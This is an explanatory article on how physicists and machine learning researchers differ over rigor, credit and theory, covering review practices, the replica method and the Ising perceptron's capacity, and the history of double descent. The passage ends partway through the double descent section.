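# Physicists and machine learning researchers: disputes over rigor, credit and theory

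## What counts as a result in physics, statistics and machine learning

Machine learning is the study of programs that acquire a skill by fitting examples instead of following hand-written rules. Physicists have worked on it since the 1980s. Most came from statistical physics, which derives the bulk behavior of matter from the random motion of its many particles. They saw a neural network, a program built from many simple adjustable units, as another large system with random components. The network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) took the place of the particles, and the data supplied the randomness. These physicists brought methods that had worked on magnets and glasses, and a habit of publishing formulas whose derivations nobody had checked by a mathematician's standards.

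Physicists' papers on machine learning reached readers who had different standards. Statisticians and learning theorists wanted theorems, while engineers wanted to see a system perform better than the last one. The disputes that followed, over proof, priority and whether machine learning has any theory at all, are hard to understand without knowing what each group accepts as finished work.

### Three standards of acceptance

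In theoretical physics, a result is usually a controlled calculation that matches a simulation. A calculation is controlled if the physicist can name the quantity whose largeness or smallness justifies each approximation. To check it, physicists simulate the same model on a computer. If the simulated points fall on the calculated curve over a wide enough range, most physicists regard the question as answered. The calculation may be heuristic, meaning that it reaches a definite formula through steps nobody has proved valid. Journals also apply other criteria. *SciPost Physics* requires a paper to meet at least one of a list of expectations, which includes a groundbreaking theoretical, experimental or computational discovery and a new link between research areas.

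Statisticians and learning theorists want a theorem with stated assumptions. A simulation can illustrate a theorem but cannot replace one, because it covers only the cases somebody ran. With a theorem, a reader knows exactly when the conclusion holds, but the assumptions that make a proof possible may exclude the systems people use.

Applied machine learning runs on benchmarks: a fixed dataset, a fixed task and a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare two methods by a number. A new method that raises the number is a result, whether or not its inventors can explain the rise. The organizers of a reproducibility challenge, in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), describe the field's usual measure of novelty in much these terms: a new architecture, a better score than the previous best, or a new dataset. (NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the field's largest.)

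Each standard lets some bad work through. A formula can agree with simulations of a toy model and fail on real data, and a theorem can be true but have almost no content. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, lists several ways a high benchmark score can mislead. The test items may have leaked into the training data. The program may have learned a shortcut, like the image classifiers that recognize cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A small change in the choice of tasks can also change how methods rank. Nguyen treats rigor as whatever disciplined practice serves a field's aims, so it is unsurprising that physics, statistics and machine learning, which have different aims, developed different versions of it.

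### One problem, analyzed two ways

In one of the simplest learning problems, each example is a point described by p numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Given n labeled points, a program has to find a line (or a flat surface, if p is more than two) that separates the classes. How often will that line misclassify a new point?

A physicist starts by specifying how the labels are generated. In the teacher–student setting, one network generates the labels and another learns from them. Here the teacher is a fixed line hidden from the student, and the points are random, with each of their p coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Suppose the student uses a crude rule that sums the points of one class, subtracts those of the other, divides by n, and takes the resulting vector as the direction perpendicular to its line.

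This student's error takes a few lines to compute. The first step is to split the student's arrow into a part along the teacher's arrow and a part at right angles to it.

- Every labeled point pushes the student's arrow, on average, a distance √(2/π) in the teacher's direction, so the useful part has length √(2/π).
- In each of the other p − 1 directions the pushes average to zero, but n of them leave a residue with variance 1/n. Together these residues have a length close to √(p/n).
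- The angle θ between student and teacher therefore satisfies tan θ = √(πp/2n), and the student misclassifies a new point with probability θ/π.

The error is (1/π) · arctan √(πp/(2n)). With p = 100, it is about 12% for n = 1,000 examples and 4% for n = 10,000.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the number of samples, n, to the number of parameters, p. It becomes exact in the high-dimensional limit, where n and p grow together at a fixed ratio. In that limit the residues stop fluctuating between datasets, so almost every dataset gives the same error. Older statistical theory mostly held p fixed and let n grow, which suits a survey with ten questions and many respondents but poorly describes a neural network with as many parameters as examples.

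This is typical-case analysis: predicting what happens for almost all random datasets of a stated kind. Classical learning theory more often seeks a worst-case bound, a guarantee that holds for every dataset in a class. For the same problem, a standard bound covers every line through the origin that classifies all n training points correctly. It needs no bell curve, only that training and test points come independently from one source, whatever that source may be. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training points, the error of every such line is at most

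(2/n) · [p · log₂(2en/p) + log₂(2/δ)],

where e is about 2.718. Put in p = 100, δ = 0.05 and a thousand examples, and the bound exceeds 100%, which is no information. At ten thousand examples it is 18%.

The averaging student's 4% error can't be fairly compared with the bound, because the bound covers only students that classify every training point correctly, and this one may not. A fairer comparison is a student that picks at random among all the lines that fit the training data. Its typical error at ten thousand examples is about 0.6%, a thirtieth of the guaranteed figure. The easy derivation fails for this student because the chosen line depends on all the points at once and is not a sum of independent contributions. Physicists first got the 0.6% figure from the replica method, a then-unproven technique for averaging over random systems.

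Which answer is better depends on its purpose. A formula for normally distributed data offers no assurance about data of unknown origin. For explaining the shape of the learning curve, or why one student learns faster than another, a bound thirty times too high is of little use. Even so, Nguyen credits loose bounds with helping to explain why networks tend to generalize better when they train on more data.

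People often confuse whether a statement concerns the typical case or the worst case with whether anybody has proved it. The averaging formula above is a typical-case result with a short rigorous proof, and statisticians now prove many such results. A reviewer who rejects a physics paper for treating only random data is making a different objection from one who rejects it for skipping steps, and the two objections need different replies.

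### Conferences and journals

A physicist who wants machine learning researchers to read a paper will usually send it to a conference. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference's main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 (24.52%). There were 20,518 reviewers, fewer than the number of papers, though each paper needs several. There were also 1,663 area chairs, who each steer the discussion of a batch of papers and recommend decisions, and many were new to the role at NeurIPS.

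The chairs name statistical physics as one of the fields newcomers come from, and they concede that existing reviewers may not be qualified to judge such topics. The conference schedule makes this worse. When authors asked to answer objections that area chairs had raised late and on their own, the chairs replied that doing so fairly would add weeks and derail the conference. These limits probably hurt a long derivation more than a benchmark table, because a reviewer from outside the field can understand the table in an afternoon.

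The NeurIPS format leaves some room for theory. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) limits the main text to nine pages but allows proofs to continue in an appendix. It also asks authors to declare a contribution type so that reviewers can adjust their criteria. The "Theory" type is for papers that contribute through "analyses and proofs". A heuristic derivation backed by simulation is an analysis but not a proof, so whether it fits this type depends on whether its reviewers require both.

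Physics journals have no common deadline. An editor picks referees, the referees report, the authors revise, and the paper may go through another round of review before the editor decides. Machine learning and statistics also have journals like this, and conferences now invite papers from them. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers from three journals with rolling review: 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. One of the 16 applies statistical field theory, a tool physicists use, to decision-making under uncertainty. Researchers can therefore reach the same audience by a slower route, though 88 papers is a small number compared with 5,290.

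### Do physics referees care less about rigor?

Physics World's *Theorists are good peer reviewers* (2023) reported that referees in theoretical physics tend to rank rigor below significance, but the study behind the report does not quite show this. Such a ranking would support the guess that physicists skip proofs because their own referees don't mind.

Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers*, collected the published first-round referee reports on 505 theoretical papers in *SciPost Physics*. Referees can score a paper on a six-point scale from "poor" to "top". Validity, the study's measure of rigor, had the highest average of the three main qualities, at 4.94, compared with 4.42 for significance and 4.41 for originality. About 28% of referees gave validity the top mark, compared with about a tenth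 for each of the other two.

Referees who found a paper original also tended to find it significant (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation), while originality and validity were much less closely related (0.38). Thelwall and Hołyst conclude that theorists who want to produce significant work should prioritize originality over exhaustive evidence. The correlations give some indication of what impresses referees but little of what gets a paper accepted, because the journal keeps the referees' overall recommendations private and the study could not test how much each score counted.

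Thelwall and Hołyst examined cases in which two referees of the same paper differed by at least two points on validity, and recorded the harsher referee's complaint. In the 49 reports that gave a reason, 22 referees complained of inadequate explanations, 19 of invalid assumptions, and eight of insufficient evidence, including one who regretted the lack of a solid mathematical result. Three alleged outright errors. Thelwall and Hołyst acknowledge that the sample is small and the sorting subjective, but the complaints are consistent with a field in which researchers argue hard about whether an approximation is reasonable and seldom ask for a theorem.

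In the same data, two physicists refereeing the same physics paper agreed only moderately on its validity, at 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier study of an interdisciplinary conference found 0.21 for soundness, though Thelwall and Hołyst, who cite it, warn that such figures are not strictly comparable. Reviewers within a single discipline often disagree about good papers. One warm and one hostile review of a physics paper at a machine learning conference are therefore weak evidence of a culture clash, unless the hostile reviewer objects to something a physicist would have accepted.

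### Which reviews anyone can read

Outsiders can check the content of reviews only where a venue publishes them, and the published reviews are a skewed sample. The older NeurIPS files cover accepted papers, while ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, also publishes reviews of papers it rejected.

Older NeurIPS files record a complaint about missing proofs only if the paper was accepted despite it. They leave out physicists' papers that were rejected over the same complaint, so they may understate how damaging it was. ICLR's files remove that bias, but they still miss papers whose authors expected a bad reception and submitted elsewhere.

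Even a complete review file can mislead later readers about whether a reviewer was persuaded. The NeurIPS chairs noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

### The proposal for a refutations track

In 2025, machine learning conferences had no official place to point out that an accepted paper contained a faulty derivation or repeated a result physicists had published years before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a peer-reviewed "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same prestige as the main program. They doubted that better reviewing before publication would help much, because volunteer reviewers have weak incentives and only a few weeks, and finding and demonstrating a deep flaw takes longer. They also considered the existing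 outlets weak. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them, and one published critique of a well-known paper had 2% as many citations as the original.

Some of their examples involve unproved formulas and rediscoveries that would sound familiar to a physicist, although none of the papers came out of physics. A widely used OpenAI paper from 2020 gave an exact formula for how far a language model drifts from its starting point when only the best of several outputs is kept, and later authors showed that the formula was only an upper bound. A paper that won an award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023 presented a method whose core, according to the optimization researcher Francesco Orabona, had been in the literature for eight years. Orabona also signed the proposal, so this is one party's account, and Schaeffer and colleagues grant that their anecdotes probably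 have another side.

NeurIPS published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues in its 2025 position paper track, which accepted 40 of 496 viable submissions. The 2026 meeting had no track under the proposed name. The closest equivalent is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. There is no good reason to credit the proposal for this change, since the challenge's organizers present it as the next step in their own eight-year effort and do not mention the proposal.

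NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) is also narrower. Failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as confirmations, but a paper must focus centrally on reproducibility, examine work from 2025 or later, and first be accepted by TMLR. The papers then appear in TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. Schaeffer and colleagues had deliberately kept the word "reproducibility" out of their title, because a result can be perfectly reproducible while the interpretation of it is wrong. There is still no obvious venue for a paper showing that a formula is already thirty years old.

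### Four complaints

The disputes between physicists and machine learning researchers are mostly about four complaints, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

The complaint about missing proofs is that a formula rests on steps nobody has justified. A later proof or counterexample can settle it. Rediscovery means publishing as new, knowingly or not, a result already known in another field. One can test this charge by checking whether the two results cover the same model under the same assumptions. Often the models and assumptions are nearly the same but not identical, which leads to disputes.

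Missing citations are a separate fault from lack of novelty, though reviewers often raise both in the same review. A paper can contain something new and still fail to credit the researchers whose earlier work led to it. Missing citations are also much easier to fix, usually by adding a paragraph to the revised version.

Physicists, and a fair number of people in machine learning, make the opposite complaint, that researchers in the field accept improvements they cannot explain. The physicist Lenka Zdeborová argued in 2020 that understanding deep learning is a job for physicists too. The fair test of her claim is whether a physics-style theory has predicted something about real networks before anyone measured it.

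## The replica method: calculation first, proof later

The complaint about missing proofs fits the replica method better than any other technique physicists brought to machine learning. The method produced the 0.6% error quoted earlier, for the student that picks at random among all the lines fitting its data. It averages the logarithm of a random sum by studying n copies of the system and then letting n go to zero. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because with zero copies there is nothing to study. Yet mathematicians who later worked on the same problems with other methods have repeatedly found that the replica formula was right. The two failures described below came from one identifiable assumption, and physicists noticed the problem themselves.

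### Why average the logarithm

A perceptron is a network with a single unit. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total. Suppose it has to memorize M random patterns, each a list of N random numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. A weight setting stores a pattern if the total has the same sign as the label. Let Z be the number of weight settings that store all M patterns. (If the weights are real numbers, Z is a volume instead of a count, but the argument is the same.) Z varies from one set of patterns to the next, and the aim is to find its typical size when N is large.

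The average of Z is easy to compute but often misleading. Bordelon, Shan and colleagues explain why with coin flips in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*. Take 100 fair coins and let Y be 2 raised to the number of heads. A typical run has about 50 heads, so Y is typically around 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The average of Y is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, some 360 times larger. Runs with 65 or 70 heads are rare, but Y is so large in those runs that they dominate the average. The logarithm of Y doesn't have this problem, because it is proportional to the number of heads, which is about 50 in a typical run and exactly 50 on average.

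Z is like Y in this respect. A few unusual sets of patterns can have an enormous number of solutions and pull the average of Z far above its value for almost every other set. The logarithm of Z, divided by N, converges to the same value for nearly all sets of patterns, so its average is the useful one.

### The calculation step by step

Averaging log Z directly is hard, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into simpler pieces. Averaging a whole-number power of Z is much easier. The replica method connects the two with an identity:

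E[log Z] = lim (E[Zⁿ] − 1)/n, as n → 0,

where E stands for the average over random patterns. The identity itself is sound as long as Z is positive and its averages behave reasonably. Zⁿ equals exp(n · log Z), which for tiny n is close to 1 + n · log Z.

The method works in the coin example, where every step can be checked. For any whole number n, the average of Yⁿ is ((1 + 2ⁿ)/2)¹⁰⁰. This formula also makes sense when n is a fraction. Subtracting 1, dividing by n and letting n shrink to zero gives 50 · log 2, which is the correct average of log Y.

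For the perceptron the calculation runs as follows.

1. Soften the count. If no weight setting works, Z is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. So instead of counting solutions, the physicist adds up exp(−β · errors) over all weight settings, where "errors" is the number of patterns a setting gets wrong. As β goes to infinity, this sum turns back into the count. Physicists swap that limit with the average over patterns whenever it suits them, usually without proof.
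2. For a whole number n, write Zⁿ as a sum over n copies of the weights, all of which face the same patterns, and average over the patterns first. Since the patterns are independent, the average becomes a product of M identical factors. With normally distributed patterns, each factor depends only on the overlaps between copies. The overlap of two copies is 1 if their weights are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. This step is rigorous.
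3. Group the terms by their overlaps. For large N, the terms with one particular set of overlaps outweigh all the others together, so it is enough to find that set. This too is rigorous while n is a fixed whole number.
4. Guess what the winning overlaps look like. The simplest guess, which physicists call replica symmetry, is that every pair of copies has the same overlap q. This is unproved, and for some problems it is false.
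5. Treat n as an ordinary real number and send it to zero. This is also unproved. The values at whole numbers do not determine what a function does in between: adding sin(πn) changes nothing at any whole number, yet it shifts the final answer by π. Conditions on how fast the averages grow can sometimes exclude such additions, but a replica calculation does not check them. The calculation also sends N to infinity before n goes to zero, and the identity needs the opposite order.

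In step 5, the number of pairs among n copies, n(n − 1)/2, becomes negative when n lies between 0 and 1, so physicists switch from looking for a maximum to looking for a minimum. Bordelon and colleagues, who use the method in their own research, put a "Bad Math Warning" next to the passage where they take the three limits in whatever order is convenient.

They expect the method to help when the problem is high-dimensional with plenty of data, the average over the data can be done by hand, and the quantity of interest has nearly the same value for almost every dataset. The symmetric guess in step 4 is most natural when the problem has a single best solution, because the copies then scatter around one common point. In a high-dimensional space, their independent deviations from that point are nearly perpendicular, so every pair of copies has nearly the same overlap, with a variance that shrinks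 like 1/N.

### Real-valued weights

A perceptron's storage capacity is the maximum number of random patterns it can store per weight. Physicists write the ratio of M patterns to N weights as α = M/N, so the capacity is the value of α above which no choice of weights stores all the patterns.

In work published in 1987 and 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner used the replica method to calculate a capacity of 2 for real-valued weights. Krauth and Mézard note in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (1989) that this agreed with the number the engineer Thomas Cover had obtained by counting in 1965.

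Cover's argument needs no physics. Take M points in N dimensions, in no special alignment. A flat surface through the origin can divide them into two labeled classes in

2 · [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, N−1)]

ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are 2ᴹ possible labelings in all. The fraction that a perceptron can produce is therefore the chance that M − 1 coin flips give at most N − 1 heads. At M = 2N this is exactly one half. For large N the fraction is nearly 1 if M/N is a little below 2 and nearly 0 if it is a little above. That proves the capacity is 2.

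So for the basic problem, Gardner's calculation confirmed a result that had already been proved. Its advantage was that it was more general. Krauth and Mézard point out that it extends to biased or correlated patterns. It also handles the stricter requirement that the weighted total clear a margin, rather than merely have the right sign, so that the memory tolerates some noise in the input.

The mathematicians Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved the predicted capacity for every margin of zero or more in 2003. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, explains that this version is tractable because, with real-valued weights and such a margin, finding a solution is a convex optimization problem. Roughly, if two weight settings both work, so does everything between them, and the solutions form a single region without holes. The proof confirmed Gardner's values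 for this range of margins and gave a reason why the symmetric guess was safe there.

### Weights of +1 or −1

The problem becomes much harder mathematically when each weight can only be +1 or −1. The point halfway between two different lists of ±1s is not a list of ±1s, so the problem is no longer convex. Krauth and Mézard give a practical reason to study this case, which is that a real device cannot store its weights with infinite precision, and one bit per weight is the extreme case.

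Gardner and the physicist Bernard Derrida did the replica calculation for this case with the symmetric guess, and the capacity came out at 4/π, about 1.27. A short calculation shows that this is impossible. There are 2ᴺ weight settings. Each one stores a given random pattern with probability 1/2, and so stores all αN of them with probability 2^(−αN). The expected number of solutions is

2ᴺ · 2^(−αN) = 2^((1−α)N).

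The chance that at least one solution exists cannot be larger than the expected number of solutions. With 100 weights and α = 1.27, the expected number is 2⁻²⁷, so the chance is less than one in a hundred million. For any α above 1, the expected number goes to zero as N grows. Krauth and Mézard connect the same limit to information theory, since N weights of one bit each cannot store more than N random labels.

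Krauth and Mézard credit Gardner and Derrida with showing, in the same work that gave 4/π, that the symmetric guess must fail for these weights, so it would be unfair to present 4/π as a mistake that outsiders had to correct. Still, an elementary bound, fully proved in a few lines, changed the accepted value here, or at least ruled out one candidate.

There was a second reason to doubt the symmetric calculation. The entropy here is the logarithm of the number of solutions, so it cannot be negative if at least one solution exists. Yet the calculated entropy drops below zero when α passes 0.83. Krauth and Mézard called the overall picture "somewhat confusing" because four different values of α looked significant.

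| Patterns per weight (α) | What happens there |
| --- | --- |
| 0.83 | The symmetric solution's entropy reaches zero |
| 1 | The expected number of solutions starts to vanish |
| 1.015 | The symmetric solution becomes unstable to small changes in the overlaps |
| 4/π ≈ 1.27 | The symmetric solution's overlap q reaches 1, which would normally mark the capacity |

The row for 1.015 matters because physicists often test the symmetric guess by checking whether a small departure from equal overlaps would destabilize the solution. Between 0.83 and 1.015, the guess is wrong even though it passes this test, which physicists trusted.

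### Parisi's repair and its proof

Physicists had seen negative entropies before. In 1975, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced a simplified model of a spin glass, a magnetic alloy in which the atoms interact in random, conflicting ways. They solved the model with the symmetric guess and found a negative entropy at low temperature.

Giorgio Parisi's solution, published in 1979 and 1980, dropped the assumption that all copies are equally alike. In his scheme the copies fall into groups, with more overlap inside a group than between groups. The groups have subgroups with still more overlap, and the subdivision continues without end. The resulting formula had no negative entropy and agreed well with simulations, and physicists accepted it without a proof.

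Parisi's formula was not proved until 2006. Francesco Guerra showed in 2003 that it bounds the true answer from one side. He used interpolation, gradually deforming the spin-glass model into a simpler one that he could solve, and showed that the error along the way always had the same sign. Michel Talagrand then proved the bound from the other side. Neither of them let the number of copies go to zero. They proved the formula without justifying the steps Parisi had used to find it, and those steps still have no general justification.

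The proof confirmed the formula without changing it, and mathematicians could then use interpolation on other models, including models of learning.

### The corrected capacity

Krauth and Mézard applied the first stage of Parisi's scheme to the ±1 perceptron, with one overlap for copies in the same group and a smaller one for copies in different groups. This gave five equations, which they solved numerically. Besides the old symmetric solution, they found only one, in which the overlap inside each group is exactly 1, so copies in the same group are identical.

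In that solution the capacity is the value of α at which the symmetric entropy reaches zero. The symmetric calculation had contained the right number all along, and Gardner and Derrida's figure came from looking at the point where q reaches 1 instead. The entropy per weight is

S(α) = −ψ(1 − q)/2 + E[log(2 cosh(√ψ · z))] + α · E[log H(z · √(q/(1 − q)))].

Here z is a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and H(x) is the probability that such a number exceeds x. The overlap between two randomly chosen solutions is q, and ψ is a companion quantity. Two further equations determine both for each α. With no patterns, S is log 2, since all 2ᴺ settings are solutions. S falls as α grows and reaches zero when α is about 0.833, where q is about 0.56.

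At α = 0.9 the expected number of solutions is 2^(0.1N), or about 10³⁰ for a thousand weights. But if Krauth and Mézard are right, almost every set of patterns at that ratio has no solution once N is large. The whole average comes from rare sets of patterns with enormous numbers of solutions, as it did with the coins.

They offered several checks, including a rough argument from the real-valued case. Gardner's calculation gives the fraction of all real-valued settings that are solutions. There are 2ᴺ settings with ±1 weights, so solutions among them should run out when that fraction drops to about one in 2ᴺ, near α = 0.85. The argument treats the solution region as if it had a random shape, which is not quite true, so one should not expect exact agreement with 0.833.

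The simulations of the time were consistent with the formula but imprecise. One group's estimate ran from 0.6 to 0.9. Another's, from rather small systems, was 0.75 ± 0.05, which Krauth and Mézard called marginally compatible with their result. A better test used ten patterns per weight and let the weighted total miss the right sign by some amount. The predicted margin was −1.508, and simulation gave −1.52 ± 0.02.

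Krauth and Mézard looked for a further stage of grouping, found none over the range of α they searched, and wrote only that their solution "might be exact". The case was fairly good in 1989 by the physicists' standard described earlier, that a calculation should agree with simulation, and it was good enough for many people to treat 0.833 as known.

### What mathematicians have proved about 0.833

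For nearly thirty years, the rigorous results were far weaker than the prediction. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche proved in 1998 only that the capacity stays a fixed distance away from both 0 and 1, and Talagrand gave another proof in 1999.

The standard tool for such problems uses the first two averages of Z. If E[Z] goes to zero, solutions almost never exist. For the other direction, mathematicians use the inequality

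P(Z > 0) ≥ E[Z]² / E[Z²],

so solutions exist with reasonable probability if E[Z²] is not much larger than E[Z]². In the ±1 perceptron both halves fail. The first only shows that the capacity is at most 1. The second fails because similar weight settings tend to succeed together. Two settings with overlap q both store a given pattern with probability 1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π), which is more than 1/4 as soon as q is positive. Pairs with some positive overlap therefore dominate E[Z²], and it exceeds E[Z]² by a factor that grows exponentially with N.

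Huang traces both failures to the center of the solution set, the average of all solutions. This center is well away from the origin and moves when the patterns change. Rare pattern sets with an unusual center dominate both averages.

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, got around this for one direction. ("Ising" refers to a model of a magnet whose atoms point either up or down, like the ±1 weights.) They first locate the center approximately, using approximate message passing (AMP), which repeatedly updates an estimate from the patterns. Other mathematicians had already proved how AMP behaves in large systems. Ding and Sun then count only the solutions in a prescribed position relative to that center, and the inequality gives a useful answer for this restricted count. They conclude that for any α below the Krauth–Mézard value, the probability that a solution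 exists does not shrink to zero.

That conclusion depends on an explicit function of one variable staying below zero everywhere except at two known points. Ding and Sun checked this with ordinary numerical integration, which has no guaranteed error limits, and said they intended to replace the check with a rigorous one.

Proving that a probability does not shrink to zero is also weaker than proving that it goes to one. Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, helped close that gap for patterns made of ±1s by proving that the problem changes abruptly from almost certainly solvable to almost certainly unsolvable. Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun extended this to a wide class of random patterns, including normally distributed ones. Because the change is abrupt, if the probability of a solution does not shrink to zero below the threshold, it must be close to 1 there.

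An upper bound is harder to prove than a lower bound because it requires excluding every candidate solution, not just showing that one exists. In 2024 Dylan Altschuler and Konstantin Tikhomirov proved without conditions that the capacity is at most 0.847. A few months later Huang proved that it is at most the Krauth–Mézard value, subject to a condition of his own.

In the real problem, the patterns come first and determine the center of the solutions. Huang's proof reverses this order by using a "planted" model, in which he picks the center first and then draws patterns compatible with it. The center is then fixed, and the simple average of Z becomes informative again. Most of the proof shows that any event with a vanishing chance in the planted model also has a vanishing chance in the real one. The proof assumes that an explicit function of two variables never rises above zero. Huang proves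 that this function has a local maximum of zero at one point, and his numerical plots suggest that it is nowhere higher.

By 2024 mathematicians had proved the 1989 value, 0.833, as both a lower and an upper bound, provided that two explicit functions behave as they appear to in computer plots. The proofs relied heavily on physics, because the mathematicians needed the physicists' account of why the answer is 0.833 to prove it. Both proofs use a center that comes from equations David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer wrote down for spin glasses in 1977, which AMP solves step by step.

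### A computer-assisted claim from 2026

Ding and Sun's paper appeared in a journal in 2025 with its numerical condition still listed as a hypothesis. In July 2026 Shmalo, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, claimed to have removed both conditions. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) reports a computer-assisted verification of the two functions and puts the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

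The verification uses interval arithmetic, in which the computer represents each number by a range guaranteed to contain it, rather than by a rounded value. If the range computed for a function on a small patch lies entirely below zero, the function is negative everywhere on that patch. Covering the domain with such patches proves the condition.

This method can't be applied directly to Huang's condition, for two reasons. First, the condition concerns an infinite plane, which no finite number of patches can cover, and in some directions the function rises toward zero far from the origin. Shmalo describes a change of coordinates that maps the plane to a bounded region. Second, the function equals exactly zero at one point. Any range around zero includes positive numbers, so no patch containing that point can pass. The argument there uses straight lines drawn outward from the point. Along each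 line, the function starts at zero with zero slope, and the computer certifies that it never exceeds a curve that bends downward, so it cannot become positive.

According to Shmalo, two AI systems did most of the work. Anthropic's Fable 5 developed the main mathematical approach and wrote most of the code and the first manuscript. OpenAI's Codex audited the result, repaired parts of the code and assembled the final package. Shmalo set the goal, supervised long unattended sessions, reviewed the mathematics and takes responsibility for the paper.

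During the work, cross-checks against separate calculations exposed two errors, a faulty bound on an integration error and a wrong sign in a second derivative. Interval arithmetic could not detect either, because it guarantees the arithmetic but doesn't check whether the formula is right. Shmalo also reports that some constants in the preprint of Ding and Sun's paper fail a rigorous check, and supplies a corrected argument for that step.

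The claim deserves some caution. Shmalo says nobody had independently reproduced or peer reviewed it when the manuscript came out. The second system's audit is weaker evidence than it may sound, because Codex had also written some of the code it was auditing. But the claim is unusually easy to test, because the programs and certificates are public and only a finite list of inequalities and a few pages of analysis need checking. If these are correct, the value of 0.833 that the Krauth–Mézard formula gave in 1989 was right, and the formula was proved unconditionally 37 years later.

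### A proof in front of NeurIPS reviewers

One published review file suggests that machine learning reviewers do not simply obstruct physicists by insisting on proofs. In 2018 Benjamin Aubin and colleagues submitted a paper on the committee machine to NeurIPS. A committee machine is a network whose output is the majority vote of a small layer of hidden units, each of which works like a perceptron.

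The paper used the teacher–student setting and the high-dimensional limit from the previous section. The teacher's weights are random, and the number of hidden units stays fixed while the numbers of inputs and examples grow. Physicists had long before used the replica method to derive a formula for the best achievable error of such networks, and Aubin and colleagues proved it.

They used adaptive interpolation, a descendant of Guerra's technique. *The adaptive interpolation method*, the 2017 paper that introduced it, also presents a practical use for replica formulas, as a guide to the fundamental limits of message-passing algorithms such as AMP. Aubin and colleagues studied these limits too. They gave a version of AMP for the committee machine and found situations where it fails even though the examples contain enough information to learn the teacher.

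NeurIPS (2018) published three reviews of the paper. Reviewer 1 strongly supported it and valued the proof, which the reviewer summed up as showing that the heuristics were correct. The reviewer did not regard the unproved formula as suspect, and described the earlier replica work on two-layer networks as "well-established and widely believed to be reliable". The reviewer also asked whether the results could extend to more than two layers.

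Reviewer 2 was less enthusiastic, partly because of the proof, and found the rigorous sections "a bit too technical" and unlikely to attract much interest. To reach more readers, the reviewer suggested addressing what happens if the units have adjustable thresholds, whether AMP always converges, and how the results relate to recent machine learning research on spurious local minima, which are poor solutions where training can get stuck. Reviewer 3 thought a rigorous treatment was important because the physicists' tools appeared to be among the most powerful available for analyzing learning.

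Two of the three reviewers gave the paper credit for proving something, and the third treated the proof as a burden on the reader. None of them called the older replica calculations worthless. This is one accepted paper, and it included a proof, so we can't tell from the reviews how the same people would have scored the formula and simulations alone. The reviews are still evidence against the idea that all reviewers at machine learning conferences apply the theorem standard. At least one apparently cared more about whether the paper connected to questions the field was already asking, and more rigor would not address that objection.

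The proof made the formula for the best achievable error certain without changing it. It did not settle whether learning is inherently hard in the situations where AMP falls short of what is possible in principle. That gap suggests inherent hardness only if no other fast algorithm can beat AMP, which Reviewer 1 described as widely conjectured. None of the three reviewers objected to the assumption.

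## Double descent and ridge regression: one curve derived many times

Few machine learning researchers knew the older physics literature as well as the committee-machine paper's first reviewer did. In 2019 a widely read article coined the name "double descent" for an effect it called previously unknown, although physicists had plotted it thirty years earlier. In double descent, a model's test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak where the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again.

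For linear models, the whole double descent curve follows from a three-line formula. At least eight teams published versions of that formula between 1999 and 2024. They used several methods and credited one another unevenly.

### What the 2019 article claimed

Large neural networks often reach zero training error and still predict well. Statistics students learn to expect a different pattern, in which test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model becomes more flexible. In this account, a model with too few parameters misses real structure and one with too many fits the noise, so the best model lies somewhere in between. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, warns that a model with zero training error will "typically generalize poorly".

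Belkin, Hsu and colleagues put both facts on one curve in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019). In their main experiment, the model combined random wave-shaped features to classify handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. With few features, the test error followed the textbook U. At 10,000 features, one per image, the model fit the training data exactly but did no better than guessing on new images. With more features, the test error fell again, ending below the bottom of the U. For a small neural network trained on 4,000 images in ten classes, the test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

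They attributed the second fall to a preference for smooth functions. Past the peak, many functions fit the data exactly, and the student takes the one with the smallest weights. A larger model has more exact fits to choose from, so the smallest weights among them are smaller. In the 2018 preprint of the same article, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues fitted ten data points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The scaled size of the weights fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve looked much smoother.

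The article's summary for general readers described the pattern as "previously unknown", and a passage headed "Historical Absence" explained how people could have missed it. Statisticians who worked with linear models usually fixed a small set of features in advance. Those who used richer models almost always added regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions, which flattens the peak. People training neural networks usually ended training once the test error stopped improving, which also hides the peak.

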